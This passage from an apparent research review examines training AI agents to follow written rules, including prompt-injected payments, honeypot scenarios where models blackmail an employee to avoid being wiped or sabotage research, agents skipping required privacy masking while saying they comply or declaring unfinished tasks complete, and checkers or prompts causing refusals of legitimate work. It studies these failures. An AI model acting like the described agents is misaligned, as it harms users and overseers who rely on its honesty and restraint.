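The checker also allows some calls that it shouldn't. Its calendar rule is satisfied if the user asked for any change, even an unrelated one. Its payment rule is satisfied if the recipient is already in the account's history. In 8 of 288 attacked banking runs, Yu and colleagues saw an agent make an injected payment to such a recipient. Training on the checker's verdicts treats both kinds of call as compliant.

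Compiling rules automatically can produce much worse errors. The language model turned a sentence telling staff to authenticate customers first into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate customers, until the customer was authenticated. When Yu and colleagues switched off their mechanical tests, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

A rule can also pass those tests and still mean the opposite of what the policy intends. One sentence told agents to make sure a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiled rule banned payment requests while a bill was overdue. That rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. Yu and colleagues found this error and the calendar error by replaying the rules over old runs, but they left the rules unchanged for the experiments. They recommend running a similar test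 before any training.

Some disagreements about whether an action is allowed have no correct answer because the policy is ambiguous. The airline's policy requires the customer to confirm before any change, which could mean that every change needs its own confirmation or that one "yes" can cover several announced changes. Under the first reading, 66% of one untrained agent's changes broke the rules, compared with 37% under the second. An agent trained on a checker's verdicts learns whichever reading the checker's author chose.

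### Keeping the checker after training

A developer can keep using the checker after training, in the same role as the true mask in Craftax. Yu tested both agents with and without the checker running.

| Agent | Checker | Tasks completed | Successful attacks | Runs with a blocked call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Off | 35.5% | 12.4% | – |
| Untrained | On | 32.2% | 0.0% | 39.2% |
| Trained | Off | 40.0% | 0.4% | – |
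| Trained | On | 36.0% | 0.0% | 8.8% |

The checker stopped every attack even when the agent had not been trained. Training made the agent somewhat more useful, and the checker blocked it less than a quarter as often. Without the checker, the trained agent still broke a rule in about one run in eleven, which is far too often for an agent that moves money.

Stronger models also need a safeguard. Shang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 with requests designed to provoke violations. With the written policy in its prompt, the model carried out at least one violating call in 13–15% of episodes, compared with more than 98% without the policy. With the policy, it also refused about 9% of legitimate requests.

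Keeping the same checker at run time doesn't protect against its gaps, since it allows the same calls that it approved in training. Its effect on how many tasks the agent completes also depends on the job. In a workplace chat suite, Yu and colleagues found that their checker cut completed tasks from 90.5% to 14.3%, because the legitimate work involved channels and links that the agent found by reading, which is also how it would find an attacker's. For the airline, the agent completed tasks more reliably with the checker. The share it could complete twice in a row rose from 27% to 41%, because blocking a forbidden change gave the agent a chance to do something else.

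The checker's response to a violation also matters. Elkoussy and Perez tested two responses with seven untrained models. Blocking the call with a warning raised compliance in five of them. Ending the run after repeated violations lowered the share of correct answers in all seven.

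## Rules taught through documents instead of examples

Yu's preference training could teach an agent only about actions that occurred in its training runs. Similarly, Marosi and Antal's chess models did badly at answering checks because their training had never covered it. Written rules might fill such gaps. A language model could read about the 30-day refund deadline during training and then apply it to late returns, even if none of its examples included one. Several groups tested this idea in 2025 and 2026. Reading about rules usually helped, but it rarely made a model follow a rule reliably when no example showed how.

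### Reading the specification first

AI developers often write a specification of how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and then fine-tune the model on conversations that follow it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, added a stage between this fine-tuning and pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of ordinary text. The added stage, called midtraining, continues the same kind of prediction on synthetic documents that discuss the specification and the reasons behind it. Its loss measures how well the model predicts the documents, not whether it does what they recommend.

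Li and colleagues' simplest experiment used chat transcripts that express preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone with these preferences might like affordable things, or American things, or just those cheeses. The researchers wrote one specification that attributed the preferences to valuing affordability and another that attributed them to attachment to America. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each specification, then trained both copies on the same cheese transcripts. The copy trained on the affordability documents then preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the other favoured more pro-American positions on economics and culture. Models that had read the documents but not the transcripts showed these values less strongly.

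The shop's recordings are ambiguous in the same way, because staff who never pay cash at 45 days may be following a rule or a habit. Documents might determine which explanation a model learns, which more recordings of the same kind can't do.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment with six models and got less consistent results. They checked whether the documents changed what the model learned from the transcripts, or simply changed its opinions directly. If T measures how strongly a model's answers express a value, the test is whether

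[ T(documents and transcripts) − T(transcripts only) ] − [ T(documents only) − T(neither) ] > 0

If the documents raise T by 0.2 both with and without the transcripts, the result is zero, and the documents had only a direct effect. Six models and two values gave twelve results, of which six were clearly positive, one was borderline and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama's result was 0.16 for the American value, and there was no clear effect for affordability. Baines and colleagues ran each condition once, instead of four times as in the original, and had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring. Their results still suggest that documents can change how a model interprets examples, but don't do so dependably.

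### Fewer harmful actions by an email agent

A more serious test put the model in charge of a company's email. The model discovered that the company might replace it and that it could prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. These actions would work, but they were forbidden. The specification explained, among other things, how fear of termination can distort judgement and why good ends may not justify harmful means. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations without tools, so the test was out-of-distribution.

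| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples with reasoning | 5% | 7% |

When Baines and colleagues tested the released models, they got similar rates for the last row, 3% and 11%. Neither documents alone nor examples alone came close to these rates. Li and colleagues also varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. Models that had read the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples to do as well as models that hadn't. With the most examples, though, Qwen3 approached zero harmful actions whether or not it had read the documents, so a developer with plenty of good examples may gain little from adding documents.

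The content of the specification mattered too. Li and colleagues compared a bare list of five rules with two longer versions, one that explained the reason for each rule and one that divided the rules into many subrules. Both longer versions led to fewer harmful actions than the bare list, with the same amount of training text. Explanations worked better than subrules at preventing the model from reinterpreting its safety rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate of such reinterpretation was 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

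This is good evidence that documents can help a model apply a specification in an unfamiliar situation. It is weaker evidence about rules the model never sees demonstrated, because the example conversations followed the same specification in an easier setting.

### A shipping charter with two held-out rules

Baines and colleagues tested undemonstrated rules directly. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages, and a charter that determines every choice. A crew qualifies only if it meets three conditions:

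- its skill is at least equal to the voyage's difficulty
- it has completed fewer than three voyages this week
- it has any specialty that the voyage requires

The voyage goes to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages this year. Ties go to the crew that has waited longest since its last assignment, then to the one with the most deferrals this quarter, then to the one with the lowest registry number. Price appears nowhere in the charter, so a dispatcher who wants to save money will often choose differently.

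The models trained on documents about all seven clauses, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. After general training as assistants, they trained on 8,192 example assignments, which were decided by only five of the clauses. The other two, the weekly limit and the deferral tie-break, were held-out rules, meaning that the documents covered them but the examples in this final stage never applied them. The weekly limit, for instance, forbids choosing a crew that has already made three voyages that week, even if it is the cheapest and could do the job.

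In this test, every example showed the dispatcher following the charter when a cheaper crew was available. On the five demonstrated clauses, models that had read only unrelated text chose the right crew 96–98% of the time, so the documents were hardly needed there. On the held-out clauses, reading the charter documents raised adherence from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B.

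Even this gain depended partly on examples, because about half of the charter documents walked through specific cases. When Baines and colleagues replaced such documents for the two held-out clauses with the same amount of general description, the gain was "reduced by a factor of" 0.73 for GLM and 0.35 for Gemma. This could mean that the gains were multiplied by these numbers, so GLM's fell from 34 points to about 25 and Gemma's from 11 to about 4. It could also mean that the gains shrank by 73% and 35%, to about 9 points for GLM and 7 for Gemma. Either way, both models followed the held-out clauses less than half the time.

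The descriptions also contained some examples. One sample memo names a crew with three deferrals and another with one, and explains which takes precedence. Descriptions without any examples might therefore have worked even less well.

A similar test with Gemma 3 12B removed the worked cases for all seven clauses from the documents. The fine-tuning examples were consistent with both the charter and a preference for low prices. On the demonstrated clauses, the original documents raised charter-following from 22% to 65%, while documents with descriptions alone raised it to 37%. Neither set of documents raised charter-following much on the held-out clauses.

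### Demonstrating some rules can weaken the others

Baines and colleagues also invented "Python 4", a version of the Python programming language with strange rules. For example, every line ends in two semicolons, and the logical operators AND and OR are in capitals. The models read documents about eight rules, then trained on solutions to programming problems that used only four of them. The table shows how often the models used those four rules, and how often they used the other four, on questions designed to call for them.

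| Model and rules | No example solutions | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, demonstrated rules | 76% | 90% | 91% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, held-out rules | 75% | 68% | 50% |
| Gemma 4 31B, held-out rules | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| Gemma 4 12B, held-out rules | 48% | 25% | 9% |

GLM used the held-out rules as often as the others before it saw any example solutions. So documents can teach rules that fine-tuning examples never show, although these documents contained sample code. Fine-tuning on the example solutions then made GLM use the held-out rules less often, even though the solutions never contradicted those rules.

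Part of the fall may be harmless, because one held-out rule lets programmers multiply matrices with a special operator, and a program can follow the rules of Python 4 without it. But capitalised operators are expected in Python 4, and GLM's use of them fell from 65% to 22%. If a company demonstrates its ten most common rules and relies on documents for the rest, the demonstrations may weaken what the model learned from the documents.

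### A few examples that break the charter

In another set of shipping experiments, most or all of the fine-tuning examples were ambiguous, because the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. One GLM model had been trained on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, and a third only on unrelated text. The test used voyages on which the charter's choice was not the cheapest crew. The table shows how often each model chose the charter's crew.

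| Fine-tuning examples | Read about the charter | Read unrelated text | Read about profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ambiguous | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 2% favour the cheapest crew | 13% | 5% | 0% |
| 2% favour the charter's crew | 92% | 77% | 38% |

When the examples were ambiguous, the documents almost completely determined the model's behaviour, much as in the cheese experiment. But replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut charter-following from 90% to 13%. Training on a billion tokens about the charter, instead of 190 million, hardly helped, as charter-following still fell to 17%.

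The documents are probably stronger than the 2% figure suggests. The other 98% of examples fitted both motives, so the only evidence in the fine-tuning about which motive to follow came from the 164 examples, all of which broke the charter. The equivalent in a shop's records would be staff paying cash on every late return. If staff broke the deadline only occasionally, the records would give the model evidence on both sides. Baines and colleagues tried a mixture like this, and it also removed most of the documents' effect. In that mixture, 10% of examples favoured the charter, 10% favoured the cheapest crew and the rest were ambiguous.

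Documents offered more protection in the email test, where the examples that weren't reversed showed the specification being followed. Reversing 2% of the examples raised Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions from 6% to 31% if it had read the documents, and from 44% to 65% if it hadn't. With 20% reversed, the rate for the model that had read the documents returned to 67%, where it was before any of this training.

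The conflicting examples also made the shipping model sensitive to price. Without them, it kept choosing the charter's crew even as that crew became more expensive relative to the cheapest one. With them, it followed the charter far less often as the price difference grew.

Asking the model about the charter would not have revealed the change. The models with and without the 164 examples did about equally well on a quiz about its seven clauses. Both could list the charter's criteria when asked how to choose a crew, and they gave answers that put following rules ahead of profit. Balogh and Jelasity's chess model likewise played illegal moves although its features contained the information needed to reject them. A developer who tests only what a model can recite could easily approve one that breaks the rules in most cases where following them costs money.

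Baines and colleagues found that mentioning the charter by name in the prompt did not make Gemma 3 27B follow it more often. Only putting the full text of the rules in the prompt made a significant difference.

### Reinforcement learning on ambiguous tasks

Documents also had less influence when the final training stage used reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Baines and colleagues tested this with a Gemma 4 model, again training on voyages where choosing the cheapest crew also followed the charter. After imitation, the model that had read the charter followed it more often than the control did, by 34 points according to the main text and 20 according to the full results. After reinforcement learning without written-out reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both models usually chose the cheapest crew. In training, a model could earn full reward whether it aimed to save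 money or to follow the charter.

When the model could reason before answering, the documents helped moderately before reinforcement learning and slightly less after it. The model often used ideas from the charter to narrow the options, sometimes quoting it, but still chose the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or disregarded them.

Most of these results come from a single training run per condition, in a simple invented task. The researchers copied public methods, and they expect that leading AI companies have better ones. However, the effect of the conflicting examples is too large, and appears in too many models, to be chance.

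### Stories about good and bad AI

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports mostly negative results with a different kind of document. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 synthetic articles, stories and textbook passages in which an AI faces a choice and does the right thing. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents in which the AI misbehaves, and a third on neither set. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering, without any safety training.

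On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models ranked as expected, and the one that had read about good behaviour did best. The differences were smaller than in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which supplied the documents. On more realistic tests, the ranking disappeared. When the models worked as agents, their average scores were about the same. In conversations, both sets of documents tended to improve behaviour, and on one benchmark the model that had read about misbehaviour did best. Like Caruana's shuffled labels, this comparison helps show whether an effect comes from the content of the training or from having the extra training at all. If opposite messages have similar effects, the benefit probably doesn't come from the message. OpenAI suggests that the documents may simply have made the topic of AI alignment more prominent to the model.

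These findings don't contradict those of Li and colleagues, because the experiments differ. OpenAI's documents described fictional choices, not rules for the model itself. Its model never trained on examples of the intended behaviour, and documents without such examples fell far short in the email test. The shipping experiments used both rules and examples, so they test Li and colleagues' method more closely. OpenAI's results do show that a model's general impression of how AIs behave may not last through a large amount of reinforcement learning aimed at other skills.

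Other work has found that training on documents can help even without direct demonstrations. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, trained small add-ons to a model on synthetic text based on a constitution. The text contained no harmful requests, yet the add-ons helped models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's restrictions. Increasing the add-ons' strength improved the defence but made the models less willing to help with harmless requests, so some of the gain may come from the models avoiding requests in general. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, training on example conversations improved results on every alignment test. Training on documents improved results on most of the tests and often added to the gain from examples.

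If models need demonstrations, they may be able to produce their own. *SIGMA* (2026) starts with only a specification and a list of domains, and has the model write its own training tasks, scoring criteria and rewards. The paper reports broad improvements on tests unlike the training. A method like this could let models practice rules that no human example covers, if they interpret those rules correctly.

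### Business rules of increasing complexity

Customer-service agents usually have their company's written policy in the prompt but still make mistakes. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested a GPT-5.4 agent on airline, retail and telecom tasks. On average, the agent succeeded in all four attempts on 42% of tasks, and on 62% when a separate verifier guided it through the required steps. Long written policies also take a lot of compute to process, because they can reach about 50,000 tokens and the model has to read them in every conversation.

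In two related papers from October 2025, researchers tried to train the written policy into the model so that the prompt no longer had to include it. For *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built CC-Gen, a generator that creates policies of a chosen complexity with matching databases, tools and customer requests. One setting controls how deeply conditions are nested. A refund rule for shoes might depend only on the date at depth 1. At depth 3, it might depend on the date, then on whether the customer is a member, and then on whether the shoes are unworn.

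Category-aware pretraining first uses a language model to sort the statements in a written policy into facts, rules of behaviour, and simple or complex conditions. It then generates training text for each kind. All of them get paraphrases and questions with answers, rules of behaviour also get model responses, and complex conditions also get simulated cases to work through. The model trains on this text together with many example conversations, then fine-tunes on the conversations alone.

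The table shows the share of tasks completed. The trained models received only an identifier for the written policy, while the untrained models in the last column had the full text in their prompts.

| Model and depth of conditions | 5,000 examples | With pretraining | 30,000 examples | With pretraining | Full text in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, depth 1 | 80% | 94% | 98% | 99% | 7% |
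| Qwen2.5-32B, depth 2 | 23% | 66% | 59% | 90% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, depth 3 | 14% | 63% | 52% | 85% | 1% |
| Qwen3-32B, depth 1 | 41% | 67% | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Qwen3-32B, depth 2 | 18% | 35% | 42% | 57% | 62% |
| Qwen3-32B, depth 3 | 13% | 27% | 36% | 47% | 53% |

The extra pretraining helped in every case. For Qwen2.5, it helped more with complex rules. With 30,000 examples, it added 33 points at depth 3 but only 1 at depth 1, largely because examples alone had already solved the simple version. For Qwen3 with 5,000 examples, the gain instead fell from 26 points at depth 1 to 14 at depth 3. Qwen3 did better with the written policy in its prompt than after any of this training.

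The simulated cases account for only part of the benefit. At depth 3 with 30,000 examples, removing them lowered Qwen3's score from 47% to 44%, still well above the 36% from examples alone. The rest of the training text contained some demonstrations too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reading.

As Qwen3 trained on more examples, it got better at applying the written policy but worse at answering questions about it. Between 1,000 and 30,000 examples, the share of tasks it completed rose from 16% to 47%, while its score on the questions fell from 59 to 13 out of 100. The shipping models had the opposite problem, since they could recite rules that they didn't follow.

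On τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, the extra pretraining had a slight advantage. Qwen3 completed 31 of 115 tasks (27.0%) with the written policy in the prompt, 27 (23.5%) after training on examples and 33 (28.7%) with the extra pretraining. Each result comes from a single run.

### Reading, examples and practice

The second paper, *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), measures how much each training stage contributes. It uses a method called TriMPI to train a 7-billion-parameter model that handles text and images. The model first learns to predict text that contains the written policy followed by a worked question. It then imitates reasoned answers without the policy in its prompt, and finally practises with reinforcement learning. In that last stage, half the attempts are made with the policy in the prompt, but the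 update treats them as if the policy had been absent. This gives the model more successful attempts to learn from.

Two of the tests use decision trees up to six conditions deep. A condition might be whether a picture contains a cyan object. One set of trees is written entirely in words, and the other shows some conditions as small pictures. The third test has 24 rules about which version of a tool to use for which customer.

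| Training | Trees in words | Trees with pictures | Correct tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, written policy in prompt | 13% | 6% | 24% |
| Examples | 18% | 14% | 58% |
| Reading, then examples | 23% | 27% | 70% |
| Examples, then practice | 47% | 65% | 76% |
| Reading, examples and practice | 56% | 81% | 84% |
| The same, with mixed attempts | 66% | 85% | 86% |

Reading raised accuracy by 5 to 13 points over examples alone, and practice added considerably more. But with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, reading lowered accuracy on the trees in words from 68% to 66%, while raising it on the trees with pictures from 74% to 81%.

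The full method again helped more when the rules were complex. On four-level trees written in words, examples and practice reached 98%, and the full method reached 99%. With six levels, the figures were 47% and 66%. Outside this task, the full method lowered the model's accuracy at recognising harmful responses from 87% to between 75% and 77%.

Neither paper deliberately left rules out of the examples, so their gains mostly concern rules that the model also saw in use. Both also tested prompts that changed some of the rules after training. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3 completed none of these tasks after training on 30,000 examples, and 25% with the extra pretraining. The untrained model completed 53% with the written policy in its prompt. When the prompt replaced the whole policy, the model with the extra pretraining completed 5%.

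Wang and colleagues got the opposite result. Their full method scored 49% on changed trees in words and 83% on changed trees with pictures, while the untrained model scored 13% and 7%. This may be mainly because their smaller model could barely use a written policy in its prompt before training, so it had little of that ability to lose. If a model can already follow a policy in its prompt, a shop that often changes its refund deadline might do better to keep the policy there than to train an old version into the model.

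## Whether learning to judge actions changes how a model acts

The shipping models could recite the charter and still break it. A model that tells a shop manager whether a particular late refund is acceptable has to do more than recite the rule, because it must apply the rule to the facts. Practice at such judgements might therefore carry over to refunds that the model handles itself. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a similar experiment and got very good results. In other tests from 2025 and 2026, models judged correctly but then didn't act on their judgements.

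### Blackmail in a fictional office

In 2025, Anthropic reported that its own models and other companies' sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional scenarios. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to fix this. In one scenario, the model has instructions to serve American interests and access to a company's email. The emails show that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. The model can threaten to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe. Other scenarios let the model sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

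Researchers call such tests honeypots. The harmful actions are valid but forbidden, and they would serve the model's assigned goal. Kutasov and colleagues averaged the rate of misbehaviour over the three kinds of scenario, and that average can't by itself rule out avoidance. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, which finished pretraining before Anthropic published the scenarios, so its pretraining data could not have included them.

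### Refusals with and without reasons

The obvious remedy was to demonstrate good behaviour in situations much like the tests. The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They then used a language model to remove every response in which the assistant acted unethically, which left about 10,000 transcripts.

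| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with fuller ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewriting step | Not stated | 19% |

Training on thousands of refusals removed only a third of the misbehaviour. One likely reason is that the responses came from the model itself, which already avoided misbehaviour 78% of the time on the tests. Screening kept responses the model was already likely to give, so imitating them can't change its probabilities much. Similarly, removing violations from the runs that Yu's tool-using agents imitated hardly helped.

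Screening can also miss whatever causes the bad behaviour. Engels and Nanda (2026) studied habits that Google's Gemini models pick up from demonstrations, including blackmail in the same kind of scenario (*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*). For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the responses removed the blackmail, but deleting the prompts did not. They conclude that much of the behaviour comes from the model that wrote the demonstrations, although they could not identify which examples pass it on.

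To get better responses, Kutasov and colleagues added instructions to the prompt while the model was writing, then deleted them before training. The most effective instructions were to think carefully about the role of AI, admit uncertainty, respect established rules and leave final decisions to humans. In a sample transcript written without the instructions, an assistant that assesses boat damage dwells on how dangerous a rival system is, then declines to sabotage it. In a sample written with them, the assistant lists its obligations, points out that altering performance data would be falsification, and plans to object through proper channels.

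Both assistants refuse, but the model trained on the second kind of response misbehaved in about 3% of tests instead of 15%. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The comparison gives some support for this, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reasons, because the plain refusals also contain some reasoning, and the added instructions changed the assistant's attitude to rules and human authority as well as how much it explained. A stricter test would keep each decision fixed and swap its reasons with those from another transcript, much as Caruana shuffled labels among road images.

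### Advice to people facing dilemmas

In the most efficient dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, staff at an electricity grid must approve any automated defence that could affect more than 10% of the network, and attackers are exploiting the delay. The grid's security architect asks what the threshold should be. Claude declines to name a number and says the decision belongs to the grid's operations teams, its leadership and perhaps its regulators. It asks why an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers, the incident that led to the rule, and suggests ways to speed up approval without weakening it.

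Nothing in this conversation resembles blackmail, and the model has no tools. Yet training on 3 million tokens of such advice improved the honeypot score as much as training on 85 million tokens of well-reasoned refusals in near-copies of the tests. Kutasov and colleagues give the resulting rate as zero in one place and imply about 1% in another, but the difference is too small to matter here.

Advice resembles a permission label because the model judges an action it will not take. In the notation of the shop example, the model learns something like y(s,a), where s is the user's situation and a is the action the user is considering. But a label is a single bit, while advice explains which facts make the action acceptable or not. For example, "No cash, because the deadline has passed and the exceptions don't apply" is much more informative about the next customer's case than a 0.

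Training on advice also affects the policy more directly than training a separate permission head, because the model answers with the same output it uses to act, as with the chess questions. That doesn't guarantee transfer. The chess model trained on rule questions answered them better than the best-move model did, but played more illegal moves.

Advice also partly demonstrates how to act. When Claude refuses to set the grid's threshold, it shows the same respect for human authority that the honeypots test. So some of the benefit may come from imitating a cautious adviser rather than from practice at judging.

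### The rewriting step

The last row of the table is the best evidence of which part of the advice mattered. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted each dilemma, revised it, and wrote an answer with part of Anthropic's constitution in its prompt. It then reviewed the conversation and rewrote the answer to fit that part of the constitution better. The misbehaviour rate was 2% when the dilemmas weren't revised, which is within the margin of error, but 19% when the answers weren't rewritten, which is barely better than no training.

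A model can therefore practise judging dilemmas and hardly change how it acts. The unrewritten answers were also advice and presumably gave reasons, so neither the format nor the mere presence of reasons explains the success. The answers had to be good by the constitution's standard. Rewriting could have corrected the verdicts, deepened the reasons or both. Kutasov and colleagues describe no version with verdicts alone, which would have been the closest match to permission labels.

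### Tests further from the training data

Training on advice also worked better outside the honeypots. On an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many more kinds of misconduct, the model trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall score, ahead of the models trained on 30 and 85 million tokens of honeypot refusals. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on situations like the test reduced misconduct on the test but not in the wider audits. For a developer who relies on the test, this is worse than no training, because the developer can no longer use the score to detect the remaining misconduct.

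The same pattern appeared in a released model. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on honeypots. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between experimental models.

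The researchers also tried adding documents and stories in a training stage like Li and colleagues' midtraining. They did this partly because Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. They suspect that the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and reverts to what it learned about AIs from fiction.

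Training on more than 300 million tokens of documents, mostly about the constitution, lowered the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. Training on a large mixture that emphasised positive stories lowered it from 65% to 19%. These rates cover only blackmail scenarios, so they are not comparable with the averages in the table. The stories narrate a character's reasons as well as its actions, and many are about ordinary awkward conversations, not blackmail. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. It is unclear whether the narrated reasons caused this reduction or whether any stories about kind AIs would have had the same effect.

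Among these models, those that recalled more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less. This can be reconciled with the shipping experiments, in which two models had learned the charter equally well but behaved very differently. Anthropic's models were trained on different amounts of text, and more text could improve recall and behaviour separately. Their later training also included nothing like the 164 examples that broke the charter. Even these models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe.

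The benefits of the documents also survived reinforcement learning, whereas they mostly disappeared in the shipping experiments and in OpenAI's. The difference is probably due to the rewards. Kutasov and colleagues used environments that rewarded harmless behaviour, which reinforced what the documents taught, while the rewards in the other two experiments did not reinforce it.

### Doubts about generalization

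Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a few scenarios and a limited list of other failures, mainly on small and medium-sized models. They also don't know why documents about the constitution work better than conversations with the same content. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the honeypots, but they say their audits can't rule out situations in which it would take harmful actions on its own.

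Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from another group at the same company, was gloomier. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems had by then attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. This is a statement of a research team's priorities, not an experimental result, but it comes from people who study these models closely. It also fits the finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned little beyond honeypots from training on honeypot refusals.

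In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods for ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the search had not used, in longer conversations with an auditor, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But all ten problems already had public benchmarks, so the automated researchers could measure each attempt and keep what worked, which developers can't do for a failure that nobody has thought to test.

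### A privacy step that models skip

A company often cares how an agent does a job as well as whether it finishes. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, gave six models instructions about method and checked the log of their tool calls. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The gap in the title is

gap = V − A

where V is the share of sessions in which the model says it will follow the method and A is the share in which it does. Given 50 files to check one at a time and a tool that could process them in a batch, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the method in all ten sessions and used the batch tool in all ten, for a gap of 100 points.

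| Instruction | Followed, average of six models | Followed, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Read each file individually | 0% | 0% |
| Find and mask personal data before analysing it | 4% | 12% |
| Read three sources individually, then compare them | 20% | 100% |
| Report on each file before opening the next | 63% | 100% |
| Record a reason for each decision | 97% | 100% |

The privacy task had no batch tool to offer a shortcut, yet the models skipped the masking in 96% of sessions. But they recorded their reasons, as an auditor would want, in 97%. Shin attributes the contrast to training that rewards what a model writes but not what it does. A written reason makes an answer look better, while masking a customer's name first adds a step that a reader may never notice.

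Shin supports this with a theorem. If the reward depends only on the text, then two policies that write the same text earn the same reward, even if one skips steps. Such a reward therefore gives a model no incentive to follow the required method. The theorem doesn't prove that training favours the shortcut, and it doesn't cover rewards for what an agent's tool calls achieve, which developers also use. None of the experiments varied the reward, so the explanation remains a plausible guess that fits the pattern.

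The wording of the request also made a large difference. Shin summarises the default wording as "check these files", which may not have clearly prescribed a method. Adding an explicit ban on batch reading raised compliance from zero to at least 90% in four of the six models, though GPT-4o stayed at zero and Llama 3.3 reached only 10%. For the privacy result, it isn't known whether the models that skipped the masking had first promised to do it, because the ten-out-of-ten agreement comes from the file-reading task.

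Reading the models' answers was a poor way to tell whether they had followed the method. Nine people who saw only the text tried to identify the sessions that had followed it, and their majority vote identified none of the 15. Language models given the same text classified 40–53% of sessions correctly on average, compared with about a third for guessing. Measuring how often a model breaks a rule about its conduct therefore requires a record of its actions.

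### Knowing the rule and failing the task

*ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests judgement and action on the same cases. Its 110 computer tasks and 50 tasks for a simulated two-armed robot each have an arbitrary rule, which the agent learns from a text or a video. For example, a document might need the marker "[r8]" before its title, or a box might need its blocks loaded in the order green, blue, yellow, red. Every task has three alternative rules, so an agent with a fixed habit can satisfy at most one. The three models tested completed at most 8% of the computer tasks and none of the robot tasks when they were given no rule.

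Before its first action, the agent also answers a multiple-choice question about the rule, in a separate copy of the conversation so that the answer can't influence the attempt. On a subset of 54 tasks with rules shown on video, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 97.3% of the computer questions correctly but completed 57.7% of the tasks. With the robot, it answered 98.0% correctly and completed 19.6%. GLM-5.3-Flash, a weaker model, answered every robot question correctly and completed 5.9% of the tasks. Over both kinds of task, agents identified the rule and then failed in 53–69% of cases. They almost never succeeded after a wrong answer.

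Many of these failures did not involve disobedience. In one run, GPT-6 Astra had the order of the blocks right and picked up the correct one first, but the block did not settle into place. The agent tried several times to grasp it again, then gave up. It ended 76% of its failed robot runs by giving up, which suggests that it usually detected that the task was unfinished. Claude Opus 5.5, which did slightly better overall, more often declared an unfinished robot task complete.

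The failed computer runs are harder to interpret because a run counts as a success only if the agent finishes the whole task and follows the rule. An agent can therefore fail without breaking the rule. In the main experiment, about 27% of GPT-6 Astra's failed computer runs earned partial credit for applying the rule correctly somewhere. In the others, it may have applied the wrong rule or never reached the step where the rule mattered. Liu and colleagues don't separate these cases, so their success rates can't be converted into violation rates.

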